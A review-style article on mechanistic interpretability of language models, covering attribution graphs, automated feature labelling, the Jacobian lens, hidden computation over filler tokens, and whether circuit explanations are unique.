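Here aᵢ and uᵢ are the activation and vector of feature i at the query position, and bⱼ and vⱼ are those of feature j at the key position. A second calculation shows how much each head contributes to an edge, so researchers know which heads to explain.

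At the second "Aunt", the important heads attend to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. Other heads have already marked "Sally" as such a name by copying information from the first "Aunt". When the team removed the "name of aunt or uncle" feature from the keys of the important heads, Haiku stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted common names for aunts instead.

The extension also shows that an obvious reasoning tree can be wrong. When the model checks the statement "18+5=23", a feature at "23" for numbers separated by 5 matches the "5" in the statement, and this match draws attention from a set of "concordance" heads. If the statement has "6" instead, other heads respond to the mismatch. Kamath and colleagues found no clear evidence that the model uses the more obvious method of calculating 23 and then comparing it with the number given.

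The same heads help Haiku judge whether a banana is yellow. When the team replaced "yellow" with "red" only in the input to these heads' queries, the answer changed from "Yes" to "No". This intervention tests the comparison directly, but the team reported no equivalent for the sum.

In this extension, the number of possible routes through attention grows exponentially with the number of layers, so Kamath and colleagues replaced the transcoder with sparse autoencoders at every layer, which break each route into single steps. This makes effects through MLPs nonlinear, so the edges may hold only very close to the original prompt. The method also explains each position's attention score separately, although positions compete for attention, so finding out why a head did not attend to other positions still takes manual work. Error nodes can still hide how the relevant features arose.

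### Replications in smaller models

According to the review on Neuronpedia, several groups have reimplemented the method and reproduced many of the original findings in open models, including versions of Gemma, Llama and Qwen. The graphs generally made sense, but some parts were missing or impossible to interpret, and the mechanisms in these small models were often less interesting than those in Haiku.

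Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* puts the method to a harder test by checking whether it recovers a circuit that researchers already know. It uses GPT-2 small and the prompt "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17". Earlier work had found MLP neurons that suppress years before the start of the war and promote later ones. The graph contained features related to larger numbers, but they gave a less tidy picture than the earlier work.

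Judging by the texts that most activated it, one influential feature seemed to pick out the latest year in a list. But its direct effect on the output was to promote year endings above about 60, largely regardless of when the war started, so it would support 1762 as the end of a war that began in 1790. Another feature affected the output only when the starting year was 1711, and a third favoured small numbers. Goodfire suggests that features may behave differently in combination, and that using more than one prompt to select them might give a cleaner circuit. The study measured only direct contributions, so it does not establish which features GPT-2 relies on.

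### Readable labels and tested labels

Labelling one graph by hand can take one or two hours, so several groups have automated the work. But a program may produce a convincing label for a feature that plays a different role, or no role, in the answer. People make this mistake too, even in arithmetic. Ameisen and colleagues at first mistook a "6 plus 9" feature for one that represents a sum ending in 5.

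*ADAG* (Arora, Wu et al., 2026) describes each feature by how much each input word contributes to it and how much it contributes to each possible answer. Features with similar profiles are grouped, and a language model writes a label for each group. A second model then predicts the profile from the label. For eight groups from questions about capitals in Llama 3.1 8B, the predicted and real input profiles had an average correlation of 0.77 with automatic labels and 0.78 with human labels. For output profiles, the average was 0.81 with automatic labels and 0.65 with human labels.

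This tests whether a label accurately summarises the attribution scores. The scores are gradient-based estimates, so an accurate summary of them could still misdescribe what the model uses. In a separate case, Arora and colleagues went further and found groups they could use to steer Llama's response to a prompt designed to elicit harmful medical advice.

Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, asked GPT-5 mini to group features using descriptions of them. On 100 capital questions in Gemma-2-2B, it found a group for the intermediate state or country in 97. GPT-5 mini also saw the question and the model's likely answers, so it could have guessed which step to look for. But switching these groups off generally lowered the probability of the right answer, and doubling their activity raised it, so the groups do affect the answer. Swapping one state's group for another's,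 to see whether the model then gives the other state's capital, would test the labels more specifically.

The same method did poorly on addition. Of 1,885 groups from about 200 problems, only 12 had labels that named an arithmetic mechanism. Most referred to digits, plus signs or numbers in general. Yet in another test, a language model had to pick which of ten candidate features belonged to a group, and it succeeded 87 per cent of the time, against 10 per cent by chance. Patel and colleagues conclude that such scores measure whether a group is coherent, not whether it reveals how the model works.

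Birardi and Paulo made intervention part of their method. They run each feature on several related prompts and automatically group features by when they respond. The extra prompts help to distinguish a feature that detects the word "is" from one that is active on "is" but promotes the next word. In a test on questions about the other 49 states, the researchers tried to change the answer to Austin. Intervening on the automatic groups worked in 40 cases, on human-made groups in 38, and on random features in none. The automatic groups were therefore about as effective as the human ones, at least for this one target.

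Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) gives an example of why such tests matter. Two features in similar layers were active when a prompt asked for the colour of grass, and both seemed to represent green, based on their usual descriptions. Inhibiting the first changed the answer to "Red", while inhibiting the second had no effect. The second was connected to features for numerical colour codes. When the prompt asked for the code for green, inhibiting it changed the answer to the code for blue.

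The team then collected ten sets of three to five similar-looking features. In each set, only one feature changed the model's answer when inhibited. Claude Opus 4.7 ranked the features in each set by how likely they were to be that one. Always ranking the right feature first would score 0, and random ranking would average 0.5. Opus 4.7 scored 0.457 when it saw only the texts that most activated each feature, and 0.355 when it also saw the tokens each feature promotes and the later features it connects to.

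## Reading unspoken intermediate results with the Jacobian lens

Labelling the features in an attribution graph is slow, and the labels can be wrong. In July 2026, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. It describes the Jacobian lens, a method that reads a model's internal state directly as words from the model's vocabulary. They use it to find intermediate results that a model never writes down, and to test whether the model needs them.

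### From the logit lens to the Jacobian lens

The logit lens, which Yang and colleagues used to look for "Stevie Wonder", decodes the vector at each layer as if it came from the last layer. This works well near the end of the model, but earlier layers may store the same information in different directions. The Jacobian lens first estimates how the remaining layers would transform the vector, then decodes the result.

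Suppose a researcher slightly changes the vector h(ℓ, t) at layer ℓ and position t. The change passes through the later layers and alters the final vectors at position t and at later positions t′. The Jacobian is the matrix of slopes that relates the two changes. Gurnee and colleagues average it over positions and over 1,000 text passages:

J(ℓ) = average over passages, t and t′ ≥ t of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t)

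To read a vector h from layer ℓ, they compute

lens(h) = softmax(W · norm(J(ℓ) h))

where W is the output matrix, norm is the usual rescaling step, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Replacing J(ℓ) with the identity matrix, which changes nothing, gives the logit lens.

For example, a toy model might have vectors with only two numbers. Its output matrix maps the first number to "ant" and the second to "spider", and its later layers swap the two numbers. The logit lens would read the middle-layer vector (5, 1) as "ant". The Jacobian lens would first turn the vector into (1, 5) and then read it as "spider".

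On a single prompt, the slopes also depend on how the model uses the vector there. Averaging the slopes over many passages isolates the words that the vector generally makes the model more likely to output, now or later. A word can therefore rank high even if the model is not about to output it.

The team studied Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and numbered the layers from 0 to 100 as percentages of each model's depth. Before about layer 38, the readings are mostly noise. After about layer 92, they mainly show the next token. Intermediate results appear between these points.

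On one two-hop question, the Jacobian lens showed "color", then "Mars", then the answer, "red". The logit lens also showed "Mars" and "red", but below layer 58 it gave only meaningless fragments. The tuned lens, which learns a map for each layer to predict the model's final output, showed "red" from layer 38 onwards. The reading method can therefore make an answer seem to come before an intermediate result, which is another reason for caution about the layer-order inversion that Liu and colleagues found with Patchscopes.

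### Swapping a spider for an ant

Sonnet 4.5 completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with "8". The word "spider" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer, but the lens finds it in the middle layers.

To test whether the model uses the intermediate result "spider", the team swapped it for "ant". Each word has its own direction at each layer, given by a row of W · J(ℓ). The team measured how far the internal vector extended along the two words' directions, exchanged the two amounts, and left the rest of the vector alone. For example, a vector with 4 units of "spider" and 0.5 of "ant" would end up with 0.5 of "spider" and 4 of "ant". When the team made this swap at every token position, the model answered "6".

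The same method also changed a rhyme the model had planned. Given the line "The soldier marched into the night," the model represented "fight" as a rhyme before it began the next line, which ended "the coming fight". Replacing the representation of "fight" with that of "light" changed the ending to "morning light", so the planned rhyme also influenced the word before it.

On 50 two-hop questions, the team swapped the intermediate result for a random alternative of the same type. The model's top answer changed to match the alternative in 54 per cent of trials for Haiku 4.5 and 70 per cent for both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. As with the feature swaps in Claude 3.5 Haiku, general damage is unlikely to explain these changes.

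A swap could also work if the direction for "ant" already contained some of the answer "6". Swapping the intermediate results should then take effect at the same depth as swapping the answers directly. In Sonnet 4.5, the intermediate swap took effect about 17 per cent earlier. This supports the order in the reasoning tree more strongly than the order in which words become readable does.

### How much of the effect lies in the readable part?

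Gurnee and colleagues define "J-space" as the set of vectors they can build by adding a few word directions, typically up to 25, with positive weights. The part of the model's internal state that lies in J-space is readable, but it never accounts for more than 10 per cent of the state's variance. The rest might contain the same intermediate results in another form.

The team built a vector for each intermediate result without using the lens. For China, for example, they averaged the model's internal state over prompts that implied China in different ways, then subtracted the average over all the intermediate results. They split each vector into a J-space part, with about 10 to 15 per cent of its variance, and a remainder. They then tried swapping each part on 90 two-hop prompts.

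| What the team swapped | Answers redirected (%) |
|---|---|
| The two words' directions | 60 |
| The J-space part of the vector | 61 |
| The remainder | 28 |
| The remainder, with the J-space part of the original concept held fixed | 6 |

The small readable part therefore has most of the effect. The last row suggests that the remainder works mainly by causing later layers to write the new concept into the J-space. But holding the J-space part fixed also keeps the original concept active in every later layer, where it still supports the original answer. This may explain part of the fall from 28 to 6 per cent.

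In a simpler experiment, the model silently chose an item, such as a sport, and then named it. Swapping the J-space part brought a different item into the model's top five answers in 59 per cent of trials, compared with 5 per cent for a change of the same size in the remainder.

### A sum in three steps

The clearest evidence for several steps in sequence comes from the prompt "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =". Solving it step by step gives 21, 42 and 49. In Opus 4.5, 21 reached the top of the lens's ranking at about layer 71, 42 about eight layers later, and 49 in the final layers. Patching in a different value for 21 changed the answer only around layer 71. Patching 42 worked around layer 79, and patching 49 worked only in the last few layers.

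The team also tried swaps in Sonnet 4.5.

| Swap | Answer it should produce | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 21 → 63 | 63 × 2 + 7 = 133 | became the top answer |
| 42 → 63 | 63 + 7 = 70 | became the top answer |
| "doubled" → "tripled" | 21 × 3 + 7 = 70 | became the top answer |
| 7 → another number | depends on the number | more likely, but 49 stayed on top |
| 4 or 17 → another number | depends on the number | almost no effect |

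Inserting 63 at one step gives 133, and inserting it at another gives 70. Later layers therefore apply the remaining operations to the inserted number, so these directions do more than push a number towards the output. The model also seems to combine "times" and "2" into a single doubling operation, which an ordinary diagram of the calculation would not show.

The last row shows a limit of the method. The model must use 4 and 17 to get 21, but swapping their word directions does nothing. The first addition apparently happens outside the J-space, and only its result becomes readable.

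### Suppressing the readable part

In another experiment, the team removed the ten strongest word directions at each position over a range of layers. They kept the directions for words the model was likely to output next, so that the test would not simply block the answer. Over the widest range of layers, accuracy on two-hop questions fell from nearly perfect to near zero. Performance barely changed on multiple-choice questions, judging sentiment and finding an answer in a passage. On school mathematics problems, the removal reduced performance much less when the model could write out its steps than when it had to answer at once.

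This pattern suggests that silent reasoning depends on the J-space more than simpler tasks do. It is weaker evidence for any particular reasoning step, because removing ten directions at every position gives no reason to expect a specific new answer.

In a narrower test, the team gave Sonnet 4.5 a sentence about a trip with croissants and the Louvre, then asked it to name a country that the sentence was not about. Across 63 such items, removing the direction for the implied concept (here, "France") in the early J-space layers made the model wrongly name that concept about five times as often. Removing another concept of the same type, with a change of equal size, increased the errors much less. The model could still answer without the early "France" direction when asked which country the sentence described.

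### What the lens can miss

The lens has one direction for each token, so it has trouble with concepts that take several tokens. It reads "photosynthesis" as the fragment "phot". When the model was asked the nationality of the composer of *Swan Lake*, swapping the directions for the first tokens of "Tchaikovsky" and "Beethoven" did not change its answer. The team then made directions for whole words by averaging the model's internal state at the end of passages that lead up to each word. Swapping these directions changed the answer from "Russian" to "German". But this version sometimes finds the answer too early, as the tuned lens does.

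A list of words also leaves out how the concepts relate. "Spider", "legs" and "eight" could fit several lines of reasoning.

Some processing bypasses the J-space. When Sonnet 4.5 continued a text with fixed line lengths, it broke the lines in the right places although the lens showed no numbers. Swapping every number in the forties for one in the sixties did not move the line breaks. But when the team asked how long a line was, numbers appeared, and the same swap changed the answer from 46 to 65. The model evidently tracks the length in both cases, so it may perform a step that the lens does not show.

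Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, describes how swapping "France" for "China" changed the model's answers about the capital, language, continent and currency. It concludes that all four answers draw on one shared representation. In the full experiment, which covered four kinds of concept, only 76 of 192 swaps produced the right new answer at normal strength, and 101 did at double strength. Country swaps worked in 42 of 48 trials at normal strength, while number-word swaps never worked. So the evidence for a shared representation is strong for countries but does not extend to every kind of concept.

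### Vision-language models

In a later independent study, *Probing the "Conscious" Mind*, Huang and Wang (2026) adapted the lens to vision-language models, which take images as well as text. They tested nine open models from the Qwen, DeepSeek and Gemma families, and did most of their interventions in Qwen3-VL-8B, using pictures of national flags.

With the Canadian flag as input, swapping the directions for "Canada" and "Australia" changed the model's answer about which country the flag represents. But the same swap did not change its answer about the capital, which was still "Ottawa". A single word's direction can therefore control what the model reports without controlling the next reasoning step.

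Huang and Wang then represented each country by a set of directions chosen to reconstruct the model's internal vector. The set for Canada included "Canadian" and "maple". They ran the model on the Australian flag, took the part of its internal vector that lay along both countries' directions, and copied it into the Canadian run. With 25 directions per country, the answer became "Canberra". Five directions per country were enough to redirect nearly every answer about capitals, while sets of about eight word forms, such as alternative spellings and translations, redirected fewer than half. So when a single-word swap fails, the model may still be using the concept in a form that one word does not capture.

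#### The 40 multi-hop cases

Huang and Wang also tested 40 questions that ask for a fact about the capital, such as its region, its airport code or the year its metro opened. The model has to get from the flag to the country, then to the capital, then to the answer. Changing Canada to Greece turned "Ottawa, Ontario" into "Athens, Attica". Changing Denmark to Jamaica turned the airport code "CPH" into "SIN" instead of the correct "KIN".

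Across the 40 cases, sets of 25 directions worked better than word forms. Changing the capital's directions as well as the country's raised the success rate for every type of set, and replacing the whole internal vector always worked.

These results support the claim that information about the country affects the final answer, but they don't isolate each step. Huang and Wang excluded words for the final answer when choosing directions, but Canada's set could still include words for its capital, so copying Greece's values along those directions might supply "Athens" directly. Larger sets also copy more of the vector, and copying all of it is bound to work. Random sets of the same size would be a useful control, although copying just five directions worked on the simpler question, which suggests that size is not the main reason the method works.

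Huang and Wang also tested whether the model needs the country's directions to name the capital. They replaced the values along those directions with values from a run on a plain grey image, and also did the reverse. With 35 directions, putting the country's values into the grey-image run restored the right answer in about 85 per cent of cases. But only 15 per cent of cases showed both this recovery and a spoiled answer when the country's values were replaced in the original run. The model can use this information, but it usually has enough elsewhere to answer without it. In all three families, larger models depended less on these directions.

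### Hidden computation over dots

Greenblatt found that extra numbers after a question improve accuracy, but did not establish what the model does at those positions. In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) investigated this in two large open models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2. They put filler, such as a row of dots, between the question and the answer. With the filler, DeepSeek's accuracy rose from 54 to 72 per cent when it had to recall a fact and add a number to it, and from 31 to 61 per cent on systems of equations.

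One task was to recall two numbers and add them, such as the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon. The logit lens showed the first number at the early dots, the second at later dots, and the sum in the last layers just before the answer. When the model answered wrongly, both numbers were still readable but the sum was missing. This suggests that the model recalled both numbers but failed to add them.

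The team also wanted to recover intermediate results without knowing them in advance. They added up the logit lens's scores across layers and dots and gave the 50 highest-scoring tokens to another language model. This second model identified the intermediate results in 82 to 94 per cent of examples, depending on the task and model tested. On DeepSeek's two-fact sums, names of elements in the list helped it choose the right numbers. When it was given only the numbers, its accuracy fell from 82 to 36 per cent.

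#### Does the model use what it stores at the dots?

To test this, Brauer and colleagues paired questions that add the same number to different facts. They ran both questions, then copied the keys and values at the dots from one run into the other. Later positions read these keys and values through attention. With 100 dots, the answer to the question they copied from rose from 96th to 11th place among the model's predictions and became the top answer in 13 per cent of cases. In a similar test on systems of equations, the corresponding answer rose from 236th to 15th place and became the top answer in 6.4 per cent.

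The model therefore uses the content stored at the dots, but only as one source among several. It can still read the original question directly, which may explain why full changes of answer are rare. Copying the dots transfers everything stored there, not just the decoded number, so a more precise test on two-fact sums copied only the 12 positions where the first number was often readable. This had 93 per cent of the effect of copying all the dots, while copying the other 41 positions had much less effect, so the effect probably comes from the readable number.

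#### The logit lens does nearly as well

In the filler study, Brauer and colleagues also independently tested the Jacobian lens on DeepSeek V3. It located all three numbers at the same layers and positions as the logit lens, with accuracy within 2 percentage points. Gurnee and colleagues also report only a modest advantage for the Jacobian lens in reading intermediate results on two-hop questions, but a larger one on several other tasks. In their tests, removing a concept's Jacobian-lens direction changed the output about twice as much as removing its logit-lens direction. The Jacobian lens may therefore be more useful for interventions than for reading late layers.

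Brauer has argued separately that the lens should not target the final layer by default. In support of this, Gurnee and colleagues found that including the last layer sometimes made the readings noisier, so they stopped one layer earlier for Sonnet 4.5.

### Latent thoughts in a chess model

Some models can compute silently but do not need what they store while doing so. Kshirsagar (2026), in *The Weight of Silence*, trained a version of Qwen3-14B to choose chess moves after a series of "latent thoughts". In each one, the model feeds its final vector back in as the next input instead of writing a word, as do two of the models in Cheng and Zhang's path-finding study. Reinforcement learning then raised the share of legal moves from 48 to 61 per cent.

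Kshirsagar tested the model under six conditions, before and after reinforcement learning. The table shows what happened when the thoughts were altered.

| Change to the thoughts | Effect on legal moves |
|---|---|
| Replace them with one fixed vector | no detectable change |
| Use random noise of matching size | no detectable change |
| Remove them | small drop |
| Remove them and pad the input to its original length | small drop |
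| Replace them with exact zeros | only 1% legal before reinforcement learning, 9% after |

The model played just as many legal moves with a fixed vector, which contains nothing about the position on the board, so it does not seem to use the content of its thoughts to find legal moves. The collapse with zeros probably happened because the model had never received such an input. It is not evidence against this conclusion, since zeros contain no less information about the board than the fixed vector does. In a repeat of the tests after reinforcement learning with ten times as many examples, the fixed vector and the noise still made no detectable difference.

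Kshirsagar concludes that latent reasoning improved the model mainly by changing its weights during training. This result may be specific to legal moves, which the model might find without several steps of reasoning. The model did not agree more often with a strong chess program's best move. In Cheng and Zhang's puzzles, by contrast, transplanting a latent vector could redirect the answer.

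## How many different explanations fit one network

When researchers swap "Texas" for "California" and the answer changes to "Sacramento", they test one explanation, but the result doesn't show how many others would pass the same test. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) ask whether such explanations are identifiable, a term from statistics. An explanation is identifiable if it is the only one that meets a fixed standard of validity. To check whether the usual standards leave only one explanation, they trained networks small enough for a computer to list the candidate explanations.

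### The explanations of an XOR network

Méloux and colleagues' main network computes "exclusive or" (XOR). It takes two inputs, A and B, each 0 or 1, and outputs 1 if exactly one of them is 1. It has two hidden layers of three neurons each. Explaining the network means identifying which simpler logic gates it combines and which neurons compute them. The researchers searched for explanations in two ways.

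The first strategy finds a circuit and then interprets it. The team listed every subnetwork, tested each one with the rest of the network deleted, and kept the 85 that still computed XOR perfectly. For each neuron in these circuits, they looked for logic gates that matched its activations. They found an average of 535.8 interpretations per circuit, or 45,543 in total.

The second strategy is to choose an algorithm first and then look for it in the network. The team took a formula for XOR, such as "A or B, but not both", and searched for neurons that could hold its intermediate values. They tested each placement with interchange interventions, requiring the output after each swap to match the formula's prediction. They tried only two formulas, but 159 placements passed every swap, including at least one for each formula.

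A second network of the same size shows why so many explanations can fit. One of its neurons is most active when both inputs are 0, less active when one is 1, and least active when both are 1. If only the highest level counts as "true", the neuron computes "neither A nor B". If the top two levels count, it computes "not both". Another neuron has the same three levels, so either neuron can be read as computing either function.

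Other readings differ only in cases that never arise. In one circuit, the output neuron could compute "not X" or "Y and not X", where X and Y are the values of two earlier neurons. These gates give different outputs only when X and Y are both 0, which no input produces. A swap could produce that case, but the first strategy does not test its readings with swaps, so the figure of 45,543 probably overstates how many readings would pass a causal test.

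The second strategy does use swaps, and it yielded far fewer explanations. Four of the 56 XOR formulas tested on the second network passed. They form two pairs, and the formulas within each pair differ only in which state of an inner node counts as 1. The four formulas therefore amount to two algorithms, one with a redundant step, so the explanation is still not unique.

### Two algorithms that pass the same swaps

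An invented network shows how two different algorithms can both pass. It has four units, P, Q, R and S, and outputs 1 if their values add up to at least 5.

| | Neither input is 1 | Only A is 1 | Only B is 1 | Both are 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Q | 3 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| R | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| S | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Total | 3 | 6 | 6 | 3 |
| Output | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

On one account, P holds "A or B", Q holds "not both", and the network outputs 1 when P and Q are both true. On another, R holds "A but not B", S holds "B but not A", and the network outputs 1 when either R or S is true. The two reasoning trees have different inner nodes.

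We can test the first account by running the network with neither input on and copying in P's value from the run where only A is on. "A or B" is now true and "not both" is still true, so the output should be 1. It is, because the total is 2 + 3 = 5. We can test the second account by running the network with both inputs on and copying in R's value from the same A-only run. "A but not B" is now true, so the output should again be 1, and it is, because the total is 3 + 0 + 2 + 0 = 5. Each account makes 32 predictions of this kind, one for each unit and pair of inputs, and all 64 are correct.

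Swapping two units at once distinguishes the two accounts. If neither input is on and we copy in the values of both P and Q from the run where only A is on, the first account predicts 1, but the total is 2 + 2 = 4, so the output is 0. The second account predicts the output correctly for every double swap of R and S. So whether an explanation is unique depends partly on which interventions the researcher tries. The accuracy score defined by Méloux and colleagues is based on changing one intermediate value at a time.

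### From toy networks to GPT-2

Méloux and colleagues found that larger networks had more valid explanations. When they widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 with the first strategy and from 8 to 3,700 with the second. The number fell when a network had to learn several gates at once, though only up to four gates. This gives some reason to hope that a model with many tasks has fewer valid explanations.

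Researchers can search a language model for several circuits that do the same task, though they can't list every one. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, did this in GPT-2 for the task of picking the right name. They found one set of connections that did the task with all others set to zero, then searched for another while penalising any overlap with the first. The two sets had 1,158 and 1,289 connections and shared only 96, yet GPT-2 picked the right name every time with either set.

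Chen and colleagues argue that neither set is a backup like the heads that take over after an ablation, because both sets are active when the model runs normally. However, running each set alone shows only what its connections can do, which does not establish that GPT-2 ordinarily solves the task twice. Removing the first set from the full model lowered accuracy to 46 per cent, even though 1,193 of the second set's connections remained. The two sets are therefore not independent mechanisms that can each replace the other.

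A stricter standard for success also excluded some of the alternatives. Using another search method, Chen and colleagues compared circuits that only had to get the task right with circuits that had to match GPT-2's whole set of predictions. The least similar pair had an overlap of 6 per cent in the first case and 34 per cent in the second, measured as shared connections divided by all connections in either circuit.

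### Are the different circuits equivalent?

Three other studies from 2026 tested whether different circuits or groups of neurons do the same thing: *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues); *Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale); and *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz). Their conclusions seem to conflict, partly because they measured different things.

| Study | Models and task | What varied | Measure of function |
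|---|---|---|---|
| Makou and colleagues | Five Pythia models, copying a word from earlier in the prompt | How common the words were | Accuracy on words of other frequencies |
| Mahale | GPT-2 small, picking the right name | Search method and other settings | Whether two circuits get the same prompts right |
| Yavuz | Three models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters, two-hop questions | Which of 12 neurons to patch | Whether the answer changes to the bridge entity |

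#### Different edges around a shared core

Makou and colleagues extracted 75 circuits, using four bands of word frequency and a mixed control. The circuits looked specialised, but in every model two circuits from the same band overlapped only 1 to 3 percentage points more than two from different bands. In the largest model, even circuits from the same band overlapped by just 38.5 per cent.

Makou and colleagues tested whether the differences mattered by adding the connections found in only one band to those shared by all five conditions. The added connections helped on other bands 81 to 97 per cent as much as on their own. In all but the smallest model, the connections shared by most bands recovered at least 99 per cent of the circuits' performance. Swapping internal states between bands also gave no sign of separate mechanisms. They call this mismatch between structure and function "phantom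 specialization".

Their tests can detect real specialisation. When the team trained small transformers to follow one of two rules depending on a cue, they found differences in both structure and function using the same procedure. In the main study, they did not look for specialisation at particular token positions or in features within a component, so there could still be differences there.

#### Different settings, contradictory statements

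Mahale varied seven choices that a researcher has to make, such as the search method, the type of ablation and the measure of success, by trying combinations of options from published tools. Of 15,840 combinations, 7,561 produced a circuit. Mahale then summarised each circuit in a short statement of whether it lies mainly in early, middle or late layers and how many components it involves. Two randomly chosen combinations gave different statements 73 per cent of the time. The most common statement described many components in early layers, and the next most common described a few in late layers.

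Much of this disagreement arises because the circuits ranged from 10 to 10,000 connections. Among circuits of the same size, the statements differed 27 per cent of the time, compared with 42 per cent for random circuits. That is better than chance, but still a serious problem for anyone trying to identify where GPT-2 performs a step.

Mahale argues that these circuits are not interchangeable versions of one mechanism. Pairs of circuits were both right or both wrong on 60 per cent of prompts, but chance alone would produce nearly all of that agreement. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.015.

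However, a low kappa is weak evidence of different mechanisms. The least accurate circuits were right only about half the time, and circuits that give near-random answers need not agree. Kappa can also be low for accurate circuits. If two circuits are each right on 95 per cent of prompts and their errors are unrelated, they agree on 90.5 per cent of prompts, but kappa is 0. Mahale found values below 0.05 at every size, which shows that the circuits make different errors but not that they reach their right answers by different steps.

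The two studies are compatible. Makou and colleagues changed the words in the prompts and found variations around a shared core. Mahale varied the search method and other settings, and included many poor circuits. A direct comparison would use accurate circuits found by different methods and repeat Wang and colleagues' swap, which moved the repeated name to another position. If the swap reverses the answer in each circuit, the circuits pass on the same information.

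#### Every subset of twelve neurons

Yavuz began with a demonstration by Goodfire. Qwen3-32B answers "Scar" to a riddle about who killed the father of the Lion King's main character, but removing 18 neurons makes it answer "Simba", the bridge entity. To find out how many neurons such a change needs, Yavuz selected 12 neurons for each of several similar questions in smaller models and tested all 4,096 subsets of each set. Each test replaced the activations of the neurons in the subset with their activations from a run on the first hop alone ("Who is the main character of The Lion King?").

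Patching all 12 neurons made the model prefer the bridge entity in 28 of 32 cases, while patching random neurons never did. A few neurons were often enough. In 17 of the 28 cases, either of two subsets with no neurons in common could change the answer.

Separate subsets of neurons can each change the answer without being separate mechanisms. The neurons' effects roughly add up, so any large enough subset can change it. Suppose the right answer leads by 4 points and each of 12 neurons reduces the lead by 1. Any five neurons will then change the answer, and many pairs of five don't overlap. If the lead is 8 points, it takes nine neurons, and any two groups of nine overlap. Yavuz found this pattern, with separate subsets working in 13 of 15 cases where the model's lead was small but only 4 of 13 where it was large.

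The same study shows that a group of neurons can affect a model's answer without carrying information about which answer is right. In Qwen3-0.6B, setting 12 selected neurons to zero reduced the model's preference for the right capital by 27 per cent, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. But replacing the 12 neurons' activations with those from questions about other capitals changed almost nothing, because the activations were nearly the same on every question.

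### When the mapping does the work

Interchange interventions also depend on a mapping, a rule that says which part of an internal vector stands for each value in the algorithm. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if this mapping can be arbitrarily complex, researchers can align any algorithm with any network, under five conditions:

- The set of possible inputs is countable, as it is for text.
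- Different inputs always produce different vectors at each layer.
- Every layer has some vector that leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough neurons and layers to place the algorithm's steps in order.
- The network gives the right answers.

The second condition means that a vector identifies the input it came from. A flexible mapping can therefore recover the input, compute the intermediate value the algorithm requires, and store it in new coordinates. After a swap, it can translate the result back into a vector that makes the later layers give the required answer. The algorithm then passes every swap even though the mapping computed the intermediate value.

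Sutter and colleagues also trained such mappings on Pythia models. Their algorithm for the name task first determines which of the two names repeats, then outputs the other. With a flexible mapping, swaps gave the predicted answer 100 per cent of the time even in models with random parameters, which cannot do the task. A linear mapping, which can only rotate or reflect the vector, gave a close to perfect match only in the fully trained model.

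Restricting researchers to linear mappings therefore makes the test meaningful, but only if the model stores the relevant information linearly. Researchers can test a mapping on new examples as well. The flexible mapping failed when the test sentences used names that had not appeared in training. They can also choose the mapping before seeing any swap results. Gurnee and colleagues' word directions largely avoid the problem in this way, because they come from average slopes rather than from training on the answers that the swaps should produce.

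### Stating what the evidence excludes

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) propose in *Position* that researchers making a causal claim should specify the exact quantity they are estimating, the interventions they allow, and the set of explanations their evidence cannot tell apart. In the invented XOR network, the quantity is the output after a swap. Both algorithms remain in the set if only single swaps are allowed, but allowing double swaps as well rules out the first.

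Joshi and colleagues sort evidence into three levels defined by the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Associational evidence shows that two things occur together, interventional evidence shows the average effect of a change, and counterfactual evidence shows what would have happened in a particular case. Activation patching usually gives interventional evidence. It can show that changing some components is enough to change the output, but not that those components are necessary or that no others would have the same effect.

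A review of 186 claims in 50 papers found that roughly half could be read as stronger than the evidence allowed. The count depends on how readers interpret words such as "encodes" and "the circuit", so it is better evidence of loose wording than of false findings.

Counterfactuals are easier to test in a neural network than in medicine. A doctor cannot both give and withhold a drug in the same patient at the same moment, but a researcher can rerun the same prompt with one component removed. The researcher still has to decide what else to hold fixed. Removing the name-mover heads has little effect if later heads can adapt, but a large effect if they cannot. Joshi and colleagues' proposal would require researchers to state this choice. Even then, showing that a component is necessary on a prompt doesn't establish what it computes there.

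Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, a separate paper, make a similar case with the slogan "Validation is not identification". A high faithfulness score validates a circuit in the sense that the circuit reproduces the model's behaviour, but it doesn't explain why other circuits should be ruled out. They ask authors who make causal claims to do five things:

1. Say in the abstract whether the claim is causal.
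2. Name the strategy that supports it.
3. List the assumptions in a numbered section.
4. Test each core assumption, or say what finding would count against it.
5. Explain how the conclusions would change if an assumption failed.

Lin and Liu examined 10 papers and found that none had a dedicated section on such assumptions, though six discussed them in part. They report the same result for 30 papers, but their coders worked from abstracts and basic publication details, so they couldn't check whether the main text had such a section.

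Lin and Liu apply their proposal to the name circuit in GPT-2. Under it, Wang and colleagues would have to state, among other things, that the circuit includes every route to the answer and that patching does not activate a normally idle route. They had tested the first assumption and reported large failures for some sets of heads. A numbered list of assumptions would have made those failures harder to overlook when later papers referred to "the" circuit. The second assumption is harder to check, and Lin and Liu cite research in which patching the wrong direction in a model still produced the expected change in behaviour.

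### Can several explanations be correct?

Méloux and colleagues consider the reply that an explanation need not be unique. Scientists often describe one system at several levels, and physicists can use either the Lagrangian or the Hamiltonian version of mechanics because both give the same predictions. On a pragmatic view, an explanation is good enough if it helps people predict or control the model.

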